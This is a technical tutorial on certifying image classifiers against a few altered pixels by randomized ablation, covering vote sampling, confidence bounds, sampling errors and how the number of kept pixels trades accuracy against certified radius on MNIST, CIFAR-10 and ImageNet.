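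Their method runs 115 small networks for each CIFAR-10 image instead of labelling 100,000 ablated copies, which cuts the time from 5.4 seconds to 7 milliseconds. Training all 115 networks takes about ten times as long as training one ablation network on the same machine. The guarantee has no sampling error, and it also covers an attacker who tampers with the same pixels in the training images.

Two other ideas seem promising but lack measured L0 certificates for image classification. One is masked pretraining, in which a network first learns to reconstruct images from incomplete copies. *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification* (2022) applies it to Gaussian noise and certifies robustness within an L2 distance. The other is inpainting, which fills the hidden pixels with plausible values before classification. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic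 Segmentation* (2022) uses it to defend networks that label every pixel against attacks on one contiguous region.

Inpainting would leave the ablation certificate valid as long as the program that fills in the missing pixels uses only the visible ones. It would also allow the use of networks already trained on whole images. It is not yet known whether inpainting would produce more correct votes when only 2% of the pixels are visible.

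### Mistakes and how to detect them

With the doubled-channel code, summing the channels at each position of an encoded copy catches several mistakes. The sum should be 1 for a greyscale copy, or 3 for a colour copy, at exactly k positions and 0 everywhere else.

If the two channels sum to 1 at every position of an ablated greyscale image, the program probably set the hidden pixels to zero before adding the inverse channel. This gives NULL the code for black, (0, 1). The certificates remain valid, but vote shares fall, especially on images with a lot of black.

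If the number of visible positions is wrong, k differs from its intended value. When the copies and the formula for Δ both use the new k, the certificate still holds, and the only sign of the error is lower accuracy than in training. When only the copies use it, the certificate may be false. For example, suppose that MNIST copies show 75 pixels but Δ is calculated with k = 45. For 8 changed pixels, the formula gives Δ = 0.378, but the true value is 0.554, which is too large for any vote to certify robustness to those changes. Accuracy doesn't reveal this error and may even improve, because the network sees more pixels.

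If a pixel's encoded values sum to 1 or 2 in an ablated colour copy, the program is hiding channels separately. Keeping 225 of the 3,072 channel values in a CIFAR-10 image is the same fraction as keeping 75 of 1,024 pixels, but changing all three channels of a pixel then affects 20% of the copies instead of 7%. The certificate can cover at most 9 changed channel values, which is 3 whole pixels, so a program that reports them as 9 pixels overstates the guarantee threefold.

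Resizing causes an error that checking the channel sums can't detect. The ImageNet certificate counts pixels in the 224 × 224 network input, but an attacker may edit the original photograph, where changing one pixel can alter several pixels of the resized image. Changing single pixels in the original file and counting the positions that differ after resizing will detect the error.

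## Certifying one image from sampled votes

An image has too many ablated copies to label them all, so the program labels a random sample and calculates a lower bound on the winning label's true vote share that is almost certainly correct. Levine and Feizi took this sampling procedure from Cohen and colleagues, who had designed it for Gaussian noise, and changed only the random copies and the formula for the radius.

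### From votes to a radius

Certifying an image with confidence error α takes five steps:

1. Draw a selection sample of random ablated copies, let the base classifier label them, and note the label with the most votes. Levine and Feizi draw 1,000 copies.
2. Set those votes aside and draw a separate counting sample of n copies, each with a new random set of k positions. Levine and Feizi draw 10,000.
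3. Count the votes m for the noted label in the counting sample, and compute the one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower bound L on its vote share.
4. Find the largest ρ for which L − Δ > 0.5, starting from ρ = 0, where Δ is 0.
5. If even ρ = 0 fails, because L is 0.5 or less, abstain. Otherwise return the label and ρ.

L is the vote share at which a label would get m or more of the n votes with probability α. A label with a smaller share would reach that count less often, so L exceeds the true share in at most a fraction α of runs. L equals the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters m and n − m + 1. Some statistical routines return a two-sided interval, which splits the error between both ends, so Cohen and colleagues request an error of 2α and keep only the lower end.

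Suppose "7" gets 9,300 of 10,000 votes on an MNIST digit with k = 45. At α = 0.05, L is about 0.926, so Δ must be below 0.426. Δ is 0.414 for 9 changed pixels and 0.448 for 10, so the certified radius is 9. Using α = 0.001 lowers L to 0.922 and leaves the radius at 9.

The raw share can't replace L. With 9,500 votes, the raw share is 0.950, just above the 0.948 needed to certify 10 pixels, but L is only 0.946, which certifies 9 pixels.

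The selection sample can be small because choosing the wrong label rarely leads to a false certificate. A label that isn't the true winner has a vote share of at most one half, so L exceeds 0.5 with probability at most α, and otherwise the program abstains. Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies for this step.

### How many copies are enough

A small sample limits the radius even if all its votes agree. When m equals n, L is α^(1/n). With 100 unanimous votes and α = 0.001, L is 0.933, which certifies 9 pixels. If the vote were known to be unanimous over all possible ablations, the certified radius would be 11 pixels. It takes 130 unanimous sampled votes to certify 10 pixels and 348 to certify 11.

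With Gaussian noise, the L2 radius grows without bound as the vote share approaches 1, so more copies always allow a larger radius. The growth is very slow, though. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 unanimous votes at α = 0.001. With ablation, the radius has a fixed maximum, which a sample of moderate size can reach.

Most images don't get a unanimous vote, and for them a larger sample helps by bringing L closer to the observed share. The table shows the observed share needed to certify 8 pixels on MNIST with k = 45, where the exact vote share must exceed 87.8%:

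| Copies in the counting sample | Share needed, α = 0.05 | Share needed, α = 0.001 | Largest possible radius, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.0% | 98.0% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 89.6% | 91.0% | 11 |
| 10,000 | 88.4% | 88.8% | 11 |
| 100,000 | 88.0% | 88.1% | 11 |

Going from 10,000 copies at α = 0.05 to 100,000 at α = 0.001 changes the requirement by only 0.3 percentage points. This helps explain why Levine and Feizi's median radii were the same at both settings.

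### Bounding all labels at once

The procedure above treats all votes that didn't go to the winning label as if they went to a single other label. The gap condition instead uses the actual runner-up's share, so it needs bounds that hold simultaneously for all labels.

Jia and colleagues' method, SimuEM, computes simultaneous bounds by dividing α equally among the c classes. The winner's lower bound is the α/c-quantile of the same Beta distribution as before. For a rival with mⱼ votes, the upper bound is the (1 − α/c)-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters mⱼ + 1 and n − mⱼ. Each bound fails with probability at most α/c, so the chance that any of them fails is at most α. SimuEM comes from *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Jia and colleagues preferred it to an older statistical method whose confidence level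 can fall slightly below 1 − α.

Dividing α makes every bound a little looser, so the simultaneous bounds certify more pixels than the majority condition only if enough votes go to labels other than the top two. Suppose the classifier votes on 10,000 copies of a digit, with k = 45 and α = 0.05. If "7" gets 60% of the votes and no other label gets more than 10%, the simultaneous bounds certify 4 pixels, the same number as exact shares would, while the majority condition certifies only 1. If "7" gets 92% and "1" gets the other 8%, the majority condition certifies 9 pixels and the simultaneous bounds certify 8.

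On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, simultaneous bounds raised Jia and colleagues' certified accuracy from 70.4% to 74.6% at one pixel and from 61.0% to 63.6% at five. The gain is smaller at five pixels because the range of winning vote shares that can benefit is narrower. Leaving sampling error aside, an image can benefit only if its winner has more than 2Δ of the votes but no more than 0.5 + Δ. The gap can't be larger than the winner's share, and above 0.5 + Δ the majority condition already works. The range is 10% to 55% for one pixel and 44% to 72% for five, and it shrinks to nothing as Δ approaches one half.

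As the number of classes c grows, α/c shrinks, but the bounds loosen slowly. On ImageNet with α = 0.001, each of the 1,000 bounds may fail with probability at most one in a million. If the winning class gets 60% of 100,000 votes, using α/c instead of α reduces its lower bound from 59.5% to 59.3%.

Even this small loss is mostly avoidable when only the top label matters. Voráček's *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that two bounds are enough, one for the winner and one for the rival with the most sampled votes. That rival may not be the true runner-up, but it has at least as many sampled votes, so its upper bound is at least as high as the true runner-up's would be. α is then divided by 2 instead of c. For a CIFAR-10 network with Gaussian noise, bounding the runner-up separately raised Voráček's average certified L2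 radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which takes its vote over all possible ablated copies. If L is a valid lower bound, the ideal label stays the same for every image within the certified radius. Trying many alterations within that radius doesn't improve an attacker's odds of changing the ideal label, because all of them fail unless the original sample put L above the true vote share.

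The confidence level 1 − α describes the procedure, since a finished certificate is either right or wrong. At α = 0.05, at most one run in twenty on the same image would give a false certificate. The risk is this high only when the true share lies right at a threshold, and it is much smaller when the share is far from any threshold.

In use, however, a program can't compute the ideal label of an incoming image and has to estimate it from sampled votes too. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure draws n copies and compares the two labels with the most votes. It returns the leader only if a fair coin, tossed once for each vote that went to either label, would give a split at least that uneven with probability at most α. Otherwise it abstains. With 100 copies, α = 0.001 and all votes going to two labels, the leader needs at least 67 votes. The procedure returns a label other than the ideal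 one with probability at most α. The certificate has its own, separate chance of error.

An attacker can make the program abstain without breaking the certificate. If the true vote share of the digit with 9,300 votes is no higher than L, changing nine pixels could leave "7" with 51.1% of the votes. The certificate holds, since "7" still has a majority, but a program that draws 10,000 copies at α = 0.05 would abstain more than a third of the time. It would abstain about 96% of the time with 100 copies, and it would need about 35,000 copies to abstain less than 1% of the time.

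Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a radius within which the winner keeps a minimum lead. For ablation, this only requires raising the 0.5 threshold in the majority condition. Eight changed pixels would leave the same digit with at least 54.7% of the votes, and with 10,000 copies the program would then almost never abstain. Anyone who deploys the classifier with that many copies should therefore promise robustness to 8 changed pixels for this digit, although the certificate covers 9.

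Abstentions are uncommon on unaltered images. At the settings with the best median radius, Levine and Feizi's classifier abstained on 0.45% of MNIST digits, 0.93% of CIFAR-10 images and none of 400 ImageNet photographs. Abstentions are more common with smaller samples. On ImageNet with Gaussian noise and α = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of the photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy changed less, from 65% with 100 copies to 69% with 10,000, because most of the abstentions were on photographs that the ideal classifier gets wrong.

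### The error over a whole test set

α limits the error for one image. Certifying the 10,000 MNIST test digits at α = 0.05 could produce as many as 500 false certificates on average if every digit lay at a threshold. Real digits don't, but the confidence level alone can't rule it out.

Cohen and colleagues therefore call the measured figure "approximate certified accuracy" and prove a lower bound on the true one. If a share A of N test images receives a correct label with a radius of at least ρ, then with probability at least 1 − γ the true certified accuracy at ρ is at least

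(A − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/γ) / N) − ln(1/γ) / (3N)) / (1 − α).

With 10,000 images, A = 50% and γ = 0.001, the bound is 46.5% for α = 0.05 and 49.8% for α = 0.001. A median certified radius at which only just half the images are certified at α = 0.05 could therefore be due to sampling error. Levine and Feizi's medians are safer because they also held at α = 0.001. For Jia and colleagues' 74.6% on 500 CIFAR-10 images, also at α = 0.001, the bound is 73.6%.

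A stronger guarantee, that every certificate in the test set is right, requires dividing α by the number of images. For a joint error of 0.05 over 10,000 digits, each digit gets α = 0.000005. The smaller α has little effect. For example, the digit with 9,300 votes then has L = 0.918 and keeps its radius of 9.

None of these probabilities accounts for the random choice of test images. With 500 images, a certified accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points as an estimate for all images of the same kind, no matter how many copies of each image the program draws.

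### Reducing the number of copies

Each copy requires one forward pass, or run, of the base classifier. Levine and Feizi's procedure takes 11,000 passes per image, or 110 million for the MNIST test set, and most later experiments use about 100,000 per image. With 100,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs would take 64 days, so researchers usually certify a few hundred. Prediction is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds per photograph with 100 copies.

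Much of this sampling is unnecessary. If 30 of the first 100 copies get other labels, the digit clearly can't be certified for 8 pixels, and the remaining copies aren't needed. But a program can't check the ordinary bound after every copy and stop at any point, because each check adds another chance of error. For the same reason, it can't draw more copies and test again with the same α when a digit narrowly misses its target.

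Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which give an interval after every copy. With probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain the true share. One version computes a new interval after 2, 4, 8, 16, ... copies and allows these intervals error probabilities of α/2, α/6, α/12, α/20, ..., which add up to α. The other version uses a gambler who bets on each vote. Each candidate share p has its own game, with odds that are fair if p is the true share. The gambler starts with one unit and, before each new copy, stakes a fraction (H + ½)/(t + 1) of the current money on the label, where H is the number of votes for the label among the t copies so far. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 1/α units is at most α. The method therefore rules out any p for which the gambler reaches that amount, and the remaining values form the interval.

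This suits ablation well because checking whether an image is robust to ρ changed pixels means checking whether its vote share exceeds 0.5 + Δ. The program stops as soon as the interval lies entirely on one side of that threshold. For a digit with a true share of 0.93, k = 45 and α = 0.001, the betting method needs about 25 copies on average to certify robustness to one changed pixel, but about 6,500 for nine, because the threshold for nine is only 0.016 below the true share. The program could run almost indefinitely if the share is very close to a threshold, so it needs a maximum number of copies, after which it reports the radius proved so far.

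Voráček tested the betting method on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise. To decide whether an image could be certified at L2 radii of 0.5, 1.25 and 2, the method needed an average of 531, 2,169 and 2,130 copies, respectively. An earlier scheme by Horváth and colleagues, which tries up to four fixed sample sizes in turn and gives each a quarter of α, needed 1,976, 3,593 and 4,623. With a retrained network the difference was smaller, and the betting method needed 17% to 47% fewer copies than the earlier scheme. The averages for ablation will depend on how many images have vote shares near the chosen threshold.

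Voráček also improves the fixed-size bound. Since a count can take only n + 1 values, the Clopper–Pearson bound is usually more conservative than α requires. Using one extra random number to interpolate between neighbouring counts removes the excess. With 100 unanimous votes at α = 0.001, this would certify 10 pixels instead of 9 in about a fifth of runs. With 10,000 copies it changes little for ablation, because the radius is a whole number of pixels and has a maximum. Both of Voráček's methods replace only the calculation of L, so they work with ablated copies without modification.

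*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the forward passes. Its method approximates the network by a linear function near the image, calculates how Gaussian noise would spread the class scores, and samples votes from a simple distribution fitted to that spread. This took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 for ordinary sampling, and 10.8 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 123.5.

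The shortcut doesn't carry over to ablation, because its linear approximation is reasonable only for small changes to an image and ablation hides 94% of the pixels. Even for Gaussian noise, its guarantee is weaker, because the confidence bound applies to the fitted distribution and not to the network's real votes. Lin and colleagues prove that the fitted distribution is close to the one it approximates when the spread is small, but they don't subtract the remaining error from the certificate. They note a similar weakness in a 2024 method that trains a second network to predict the vote counts. That method takes 0.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image but has no formal guarantee.

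Their timings also include Voráček's betting method, which keeps the full guarantee and does work for ablation. It took 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10, about an eighth of the time for ordinary sampling, and 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, about a fifth. Its certified accuracy was nearly the same.

### Errors in sampling and reporting

Reusing the selection sample for counting makes L too optimistic, since the label with the most votes in a sample tends to have a larger share there than its true share. Under the majority condition, the error probability is highest when two labels each have a true share of one half. Either may then come out ahead and get a bound above 0.5, so the error probability can approach 2α. Repeating the whole procedure until it gives a good result is much worse. For a digit right at a threshold, ten attempts at α = 0.05 can produce a false certificate with 40% probability.

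Using the same random subsets for every prediction causes a different problem if an attacker knows them. The limit on prediction errors assumes that the program draws its subsets independently of the attacker's changes. Among 100 copies with k = 45, the average pixel is visible in about six, but several pixels are visible in twice as many. An attacker who knows which pixels these are can influence a larger fraction of the sampled votes than Δ. Drawing new subsets for each prediction prevents this.

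Computing Δ directly from its two binomial coefficients fails on large images. For ImageNet with k = 1,000, C(50176, 1000) has more than 2,000 digits, while ordinary floating-point numbers overflow beyond about 308. Both coefficients become infinite and their ratio is undefined. The program may then certify nothing or everything, depending on how it handles undefined values. Multiplying the ρ factors of 1 − Δ one at a time avoids the large numbers, and exact integer arithmetic also works.

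Leaving abstentions out of the total inflates accuracy, just as leaving out misclassified images would. Using 100 copies of each photograph, Cohen and colleagues' classifier labels 65% of the photographs correctly and abstains on 12%. Counting only labeled photographs would raise its accuracy to 74%. Levine and Feizi count an abstention as a failure, both when they measure classification accuracy and when an attack forces the abstention.

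## Choosing how many pixels to keep

Keeping more pixels has two opposite effects on the certified radius. Each copy gives the base classifier more evidence, so the correct label wins a larger share of the votes. But each changed pixel also appears in more copies, which raises Δ and lowers the ceiling roughly in proportion to d/k. Levine and Feizi measured the combined effect, certifying with the majority condition. These are some of their results, with the ceilings computed from Δ:

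| Dataset | k | Retained fraction | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Ceiling | Correct label's vote share on the median image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 2.6% | 90.29% | 3 | 26 | 57–60% |
| MNIST | 45 | 5.7% | 96.72% | 8 | 11 | 88–91% |
| MNIST | 100 | 12.8% | 98.75% | 4 | 5 | 92–99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 2.4% | 68.41% | 6 | 27 | 64–66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 7.3% | 78.25% | 7 | 9 | 91–96% |
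| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 14.6% | 85.22% | 4 | 4 | 97–100% |
| ImageNet | 500 | 1.0% | 52.75% | 0 | 69 | 50–51% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2.0% | 61.00% | 16 | 34 | 78–79% |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 4.0% | 62.50% | 11 | 17 | 86–89% |

The last column follows from the median radius. On MNIST with k = 45, for example, at least half the digits reach the 87.8% needed to certify 8 pixels, but fewer than half reach the 91.4% needed for 9.

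As the number of kept pixels k increases, accuracy keeps rising, but the median radius peaks and then falls. On MNIST, the radius peaks at 8 pixels for both k = 40 and k = 45, and Levine and Feizi prefer 45 because it is more accurate. On CIFAR-10, it peaks at 7 pixels for k = 50 and k = 75, or about 5% and 7% of the image. On ImageNet, it peaks at 16 pixels when 2% of the image is kept.

### Why the radius rises and then falls

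The approximation for the radius from the majority condition, (d/k) × ln(1/(1.5 − p)), separates the two effects of keeping more pixels. The factor d/k falls, while the logarithm grows because the vote share p rises. Between k = 20 and k = 45 on MNIST, d/k falls by more than half, but the median digit's vote share rises from just under 60% to about 90%. That makes the logarithm about five times as large, so the radius grows. Between k = 45 and k = 100, d/k again falls by more than half, but the vote share has little room left to rise, so the radius shrinks.

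This gives a quick test for whether a larger k is worth trying. Doubling k halves d/k, so it increases the radius only if the logarithm more than doubles. The logarithm is at most 0.69, when the vote is unanimous, and it reaches half of that at a vote share of 79%. If the median image already has more than about 79% of the votes, doubling k can't increase its radius, even with a perfect network. On ImageNet at k = 1,000, the median image has about this share. Doubling k lowered the maximum radius to 17 pixels, so the median radius could have risen by at most one pixel from 16, but it fell to 11.

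On CIFAR-10, the median radius equals the ceiling at k = 100, 125 and 150 (6, 5 and 4 pixels, respectively). A better network could certify more images at those settings but could not raise the median.

### The peak depends on the certificate

At k = 15 on MNIST, the smoothed classifier labels 86% of the digits correctly, but its median certified radius is 0. Because the base classifier receives only 15 pixels at a time, its votes are split among several digits, and the correct label often gets the most votes but not the majority that this certificate requires.

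Hammoudeh and Lowd repeated the experiment over a wider range of k, using Levine and Feizi's training code. They applied both the original certificate and the one by Jia and colleagues, which bounds every label's share separately:

| Dataset | k | Retained fraction | Accuracy | Median radius, majority condition | Median radius, bounds on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 | 5.7% | 96.7% | 8 | 8 |
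| MNIST | 25 | 3.2% | 93.1% | 6 | 10 |
| MNIST | 15 | 1.9% | 85.2% | 0 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 7.3% | 78.1% | 7 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 4.9% | 72.8% | 7 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 2.4% | 68.1% | 6 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 1.5% | 64.7% | 3 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.0% | 61.7% | 0 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.5% | 51.8% | 0 | 3 |

The accuracies are for the version with bounds on all labels. The two certificates give matching results when many pixels are visible, but with fewer pixels the votes spread over more labels, and bounding each label separately gives a much stronger certificate. The peak therefore moves to 25 pixels on MNIST and to between 10 and 15 on CIFAR-10. Much of the fall at small k in the original experiments came from the certificate, and only part from the network having too little evidence.

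However, the larger radii come with lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, reducing k from 75 to 15 raises the median radius by 3 pixels but lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points.

### Errors hold back the ImageNet median

The ImageNet medians are far below their ceilings mostly because they include photographs that the classifier gets wrong. Among correctly classified photographs, Levine and Feizi found medians of 63 pixels at k = 500, 33 at k = 1,000 and 16 at k = 2,000, close to the ceilings of 69, 34 and 17.

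With k = 1,000, the median certificate among correctly classified photographs is 33 pixels. Certifying that many requires 98.5% of the votes, so for at least half of these photographs, nearly every random 2% of the pixels is enough to classify them correctly. The median across all photographs is only 16 pixels. This is because 39% have no certificate for the correct label, so 82% of the correctly classified ones must reach the overall median. With k = 500, that share rises to about 95%, and the overall median drops to 0.

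Classifying more photographs correctly would therefore raise the overall median much more than increasing the majorities on photographs that the classifier already gets right. An ordinary ResNet-50 labels 76.15% of whole photographs correctly. If the ablation classifier matched that accuracy at k = 1,000, and its correct answers had the same spread of radii as now, the median would be about 24 pixels by linear interpolation.

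A related defence offers some evidence that a better network can achieve this. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) covers classifiers that see one band of the image at a time and are certified against changes inside a small square. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer of similar size, with the same smoothing, raised accuracy on ablated ImageNet photographs by up to 12% and certified accuracy by 14%. Vision transformers may suit images with large gaps because they divide the image into tiles and relate them directly to one another. The gain may differ for scattered pixels, because a band keeps neighbouring pixels together.

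### How precisely the experiments locate the peaks

Levine and Feizi certified only 400 ImageNet photographs. An accuracy of 61% on 400 images has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 56% to 66%. At k = 500 the interval is about 48% to 58%, so the true accuracy could be below 50%, in which case that classifier has no median radius. The 1.5-point lead of k = 2,000 over k = 1,000 is a difference of six photographs.

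The median is even less certain. Its 95% interval runs from the radius that 55% of the sampled photographs reach to the radius that 45% reach. At k = 1,000, 61% of the sample is classified correctly, about 50% reaches a radius of 16 and about 30% reaches 33. Interpolating between these points gives an interval of roughly 9 to 20 pixels. The three tested values of k are also a factor of two apart, so although 2% did best on ImageNet, the best fraction is probably somewhere between 1% and 4%.

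The evidence for the other two peaks is stronger. Both test sets have 10,000 images, so the standard error of any certified accuracy is at most half a percentage point. Hammoudeh and Lowd's newly trained networks, certified with the majority condition, had the same median as Levine and Feizi's at all six values of k on CIFAR-10 and at 16 of the 20 on MNIST. At the other four, the new networks' median was one pixel higher. The top is also flat in these repeats, with the CIFAR-10 median staying at 7 pixels from k = 30 to k = 75.

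### Pixel counts and shares of the image

ImageNet has the largest median radius in pixels, at 16, compared with 8 on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10, but the smallest as a share of the image. Its radius covers 0.03% of the pixels, compared with 1.0% on MNIST and 0.7% on CIFAR-10.

The number of changed pixels is the better measure if the attacker must spend resources on each one, or if a fault corrupts a fixed number of pixels. The share of pixels changed is better for a sticker or a scratch, which covers more pixels when the camera has a higher resolution.

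The approximate ceiling of 0.69 × d/k pixels is 0.69/k as a fraction of the image, so the largest certifiable share depends only on k, the number of retained pixels. To certify against changes to 1% of the pixels, the base classifier must use fewer than 70 pixels, whatever the resolution. That is 9% of an MNIST image but only 0.14% of an ImageNet image, about a seventh of what Levine and Feizi's network received at k = 500, where its accuracy was barely 50%.

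An attacker who can change only one compact region is easier to defend against, because the defender no longer has to scatter the retained pixels. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) show the classifier a band four columns wide from a CIFAR-10 image. The band contains 128 pixels, but only a quarter of the possible bands touch a given 5 × 5 square. With randomly scattered pixels, the defender could keep at most k = 11 if Δ had to stay at or below a quarter for 25 changed pixels. Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of the images against such squares. Hammoudeh and Lowd reached 36.4% with ordinary ablation and Jia and colleagues' certificate, although that guarantee also covers 25 changed pixels anywhere in the image. The best band width hardly depended on the size of the square, whereas the best k for scattered pixels depends strongly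 on the target radius.

### Why the best fraction differs between datasets

The best number of pixels to keep is 13 to 22 times as large on ImageNet as on the small datasets, but ImageNet images have 49 to 64 times as many pixels, so the best fraction to keep is smaller. This is plausibly because neighbouring pixels in a large photograph are mostly redundant, so the classifier needs a smaller share of them.

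Higher resolution alone would raise the certified radius in pixels but not as a share of the image. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image is enlarged to 64 × 64 by turning each pixel into a 2 × 2 block of the same colour. Keeping 75 of the 4,096 pixels would show 73 different original pixels on average, almost as many as keeping 75 of the original 1,024, so the base classifier would lose almost no information. The retained fraction would fall from 7.3% to 1.8%, and the ceiling on the radius would rise from 9 pixels to 37, which is still about 0.9% of the image.

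Real photographs also gain detail at higher resolution, and ImageNet has more classes than the other datasets as well as larger images. Identifying one of its 1,000 classes, if all are equally likely, takes 10 bits of information, compared with 3.3 bits for one of ten, which should increase the required k. Levine and Feizi attribute the smaller radius on CIFAR-10 to each pixel carrying more evidence.

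All of this remains a hypothesis for ablation, because these experiments used each dataset at a single size. Gaussian noise has had closer study:

- Cohen and colleagues show a photograph of a hummingbird at two resolutions with the same amount of noise. The bird is easy to recognise only in the larger version, since averaging neighbouring pixels removes part of the noise.
- *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* reports a test with CIFAR-10 images resized to 32, 48 and 64 pixels a side. The noise grew in step with the side length, and the certified radii followed the predicted scaling.
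- *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) describes an experiment with CIFAR-10 images shrunk to lower resolutions. After adding the noise, the researchers scaled every image back to 32 × 32, so that all the networks had the same number of parameters.

The last design would also work for ablation. Someone could shrink ImageNet photographs to several sizes, hide pixels, enlarge the copies to a common size and find the best k for each resolution. Merging the 1,000 classes into ten groups at a fixed resolution would test how the number of classes affects the best k.

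MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes and nearly the same number of pixels, so neither number is likely to explain a difference between them. Their best fractions are about the same under the majority condition. With bounds on all labels, the best fraction is 3.2% on MNIST and 1.0% to 1.5% on CIFAR-10, so even which dataset has the larger best fraction can depend on the certificate. Data with few features may need a much larger fraction. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested ablation on weather records with 128 features, and the median radius was 1 feature for every tested k from 12 to 45 (9% to 35% of the features).

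### Choosing k for a required median

If the requirement is a certain median radius, the natural choice is the most accurate classifier that meets it. Levine and Feizi's results give these options:

| Required median radius | MNIST: k | MNIST: accuracy | CIFAR-10: k | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 98.75% | 150 | 85.22% |
| 5 | 95 | 98.73% | 125 | 83.25% |
| 6 | 75 | 98.28% | 100 | 80.91% |
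| 7 | 60 | 97.78% | 75 | 78.25% |
| 8 | 45 | 96.72% | none | none |

To tolerate 5 changed pixels at the median, one would keep 95 pixels on MNIST and 125 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the first few extra pixels of radius reduce accuracy by almost nothing, and going from 7 to 8 reduces it by about one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, keeping k = 150 pixels already puts accuracy 8 points below the 93.02% of an unprotected ResNet18, and each extra pixel of radius lowers it by another 2 to 3 points.

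Δ also gives an upper limit on k before training. Swapping k and ρ leaves Δ unchanged, so the largest usable k for a radius of 5 equals the largest certifiable radius for k = 5. That is 101 on MNIST, 132 on CIFAR-10 and about 6,500 on ImageNet. The largest k Levine and Feizi used on ImageNet was 2,000. Someone who needs to tolerate only 5 changed pixels there could try 4,000, which requires a vote share of 84% and might gain some accuracy.

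### When the median is the wrong target

A median radius of 5 means only that half of the images are safe against 5 changed pixels. With k = 95 on MNIST, 5 is also the largest radius that can be certified, and a digit needs 97.6% of the votes to reach it. With k = 60, it needs 82.9%. Keeping 60 pixels instead of 95 could therefore protect many more digits, though it would lower accuracy by about one point.

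Jia and colleagues plotted certified accuracy against the number of changed pixels for several values of k, counting a label as correct if it was among the top three. The curve for a larger k starts higher and falls to zero sooner, so the curves can cross, and a median records just one point on each. Hammoudeh and Lowd's results on MNIST show the same pattern for the top label. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, with bounds on all labels:

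| k | Median radius | ρ = 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 98.8 | 86.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 7 | 97.8 | 88.5 | 39.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 9 | 96.1 | 85.7 | 62.4 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 9 | 90.1 | 76.3 | 58.3 | 39.4 | 24.4 | 13.0 |
| 10 | 6 | 74.7 | 59.1 | 44.6 | 32.9 | 23.9 | 17.9 |

The classifiers with k = 40 and k = 20 have the same median radius, but which is better depends on how many pixels the attacker can change. At 4 changed pixels, k = 40 certifies 9 percentage points more of the digits. At 16, it certifies none, while k = 20 still certifies almost a quarter. On ImageNet, k = 500 has a median radius of 0, but about a quarter of the photographs have a certified radius of at least 63 pixels, nearly twice the largest radius that can be certified at k = 1,000.

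It is therefore better to decide first how many changed pixels matter, and then choose the k with the highest certified accuracy at that radius. The upper limit on k from Δ narrows the search. Among the values Hammoudeh and Lowd tested, the best k on MNIST was between about half and two thirds of the limit for radii from 4 to 16. On CIFAR-10, the best values for radii of 13, 26 and 39 were 10, 7 and 5, between a fifth and a third of the limit. Harder images seem to need a k further below the limit, because fewer of them ever get a nearly unanimous vote.

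Certified accuracy at one radius does not measure accuracy on images that nobody attacks. Suppose an attacker changes up to 8 pixels in some of the digits, and an attacked digit counts as correct only if its certificate covers 8 pixels. With k = 100, the classifier gets 98.75% of the untouched digits right and guarantees none of the attacked ones. With k = 50, it gets 97.07% of the untouched digits right and guarantees 57.28% of the attacked ones, which is better overall if more than about 3% of the digits are attacked. Lowering k to 40 improves the overall result further only if more than about 16% are attacked.

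At very large radii, a useful baseline is a classifier that ignores the image. One that always predicts "1" is correct on 11.35% of the MNIST test digits, and no attack can change its prediction. Ablation with k = 10 falls below this baseline at 28 changed pixels, where it certifies 10.4%.

The value of k should be chosen on validation images, with the test set kept for the final results. A few hundred images are enough to rule out poor values, but separating close candidates takes thousands. On ImageNet, for example, the results for k = 1,000 and k = 2,000 differed by six photographs.

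## Checking the guarantee against attacks and other proofs

The smallest number of changed pixels that alters an image's label is greater than the image's certified radius and no greater than the number of pixels changed in any successful attack. On black-and-white digits, Lee and colleagues could determine whether changing one or two pixels alters the label by trying every such change. This is impossible for nine pixels because an attacker can choose them in about 3 × 10²⁰ ways.

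Attacks also test the program that issues the certificates. If changing 8 pixels overturns a label with a certified radius of 8, and the new label keeps winning on fresh random copies, then either the original sample of votes was very unlucky or the program has an error. This test works poorly on real networks because they usually withstand more changes than their certificates cover, so a slightly inflated radius goes unnoticed.

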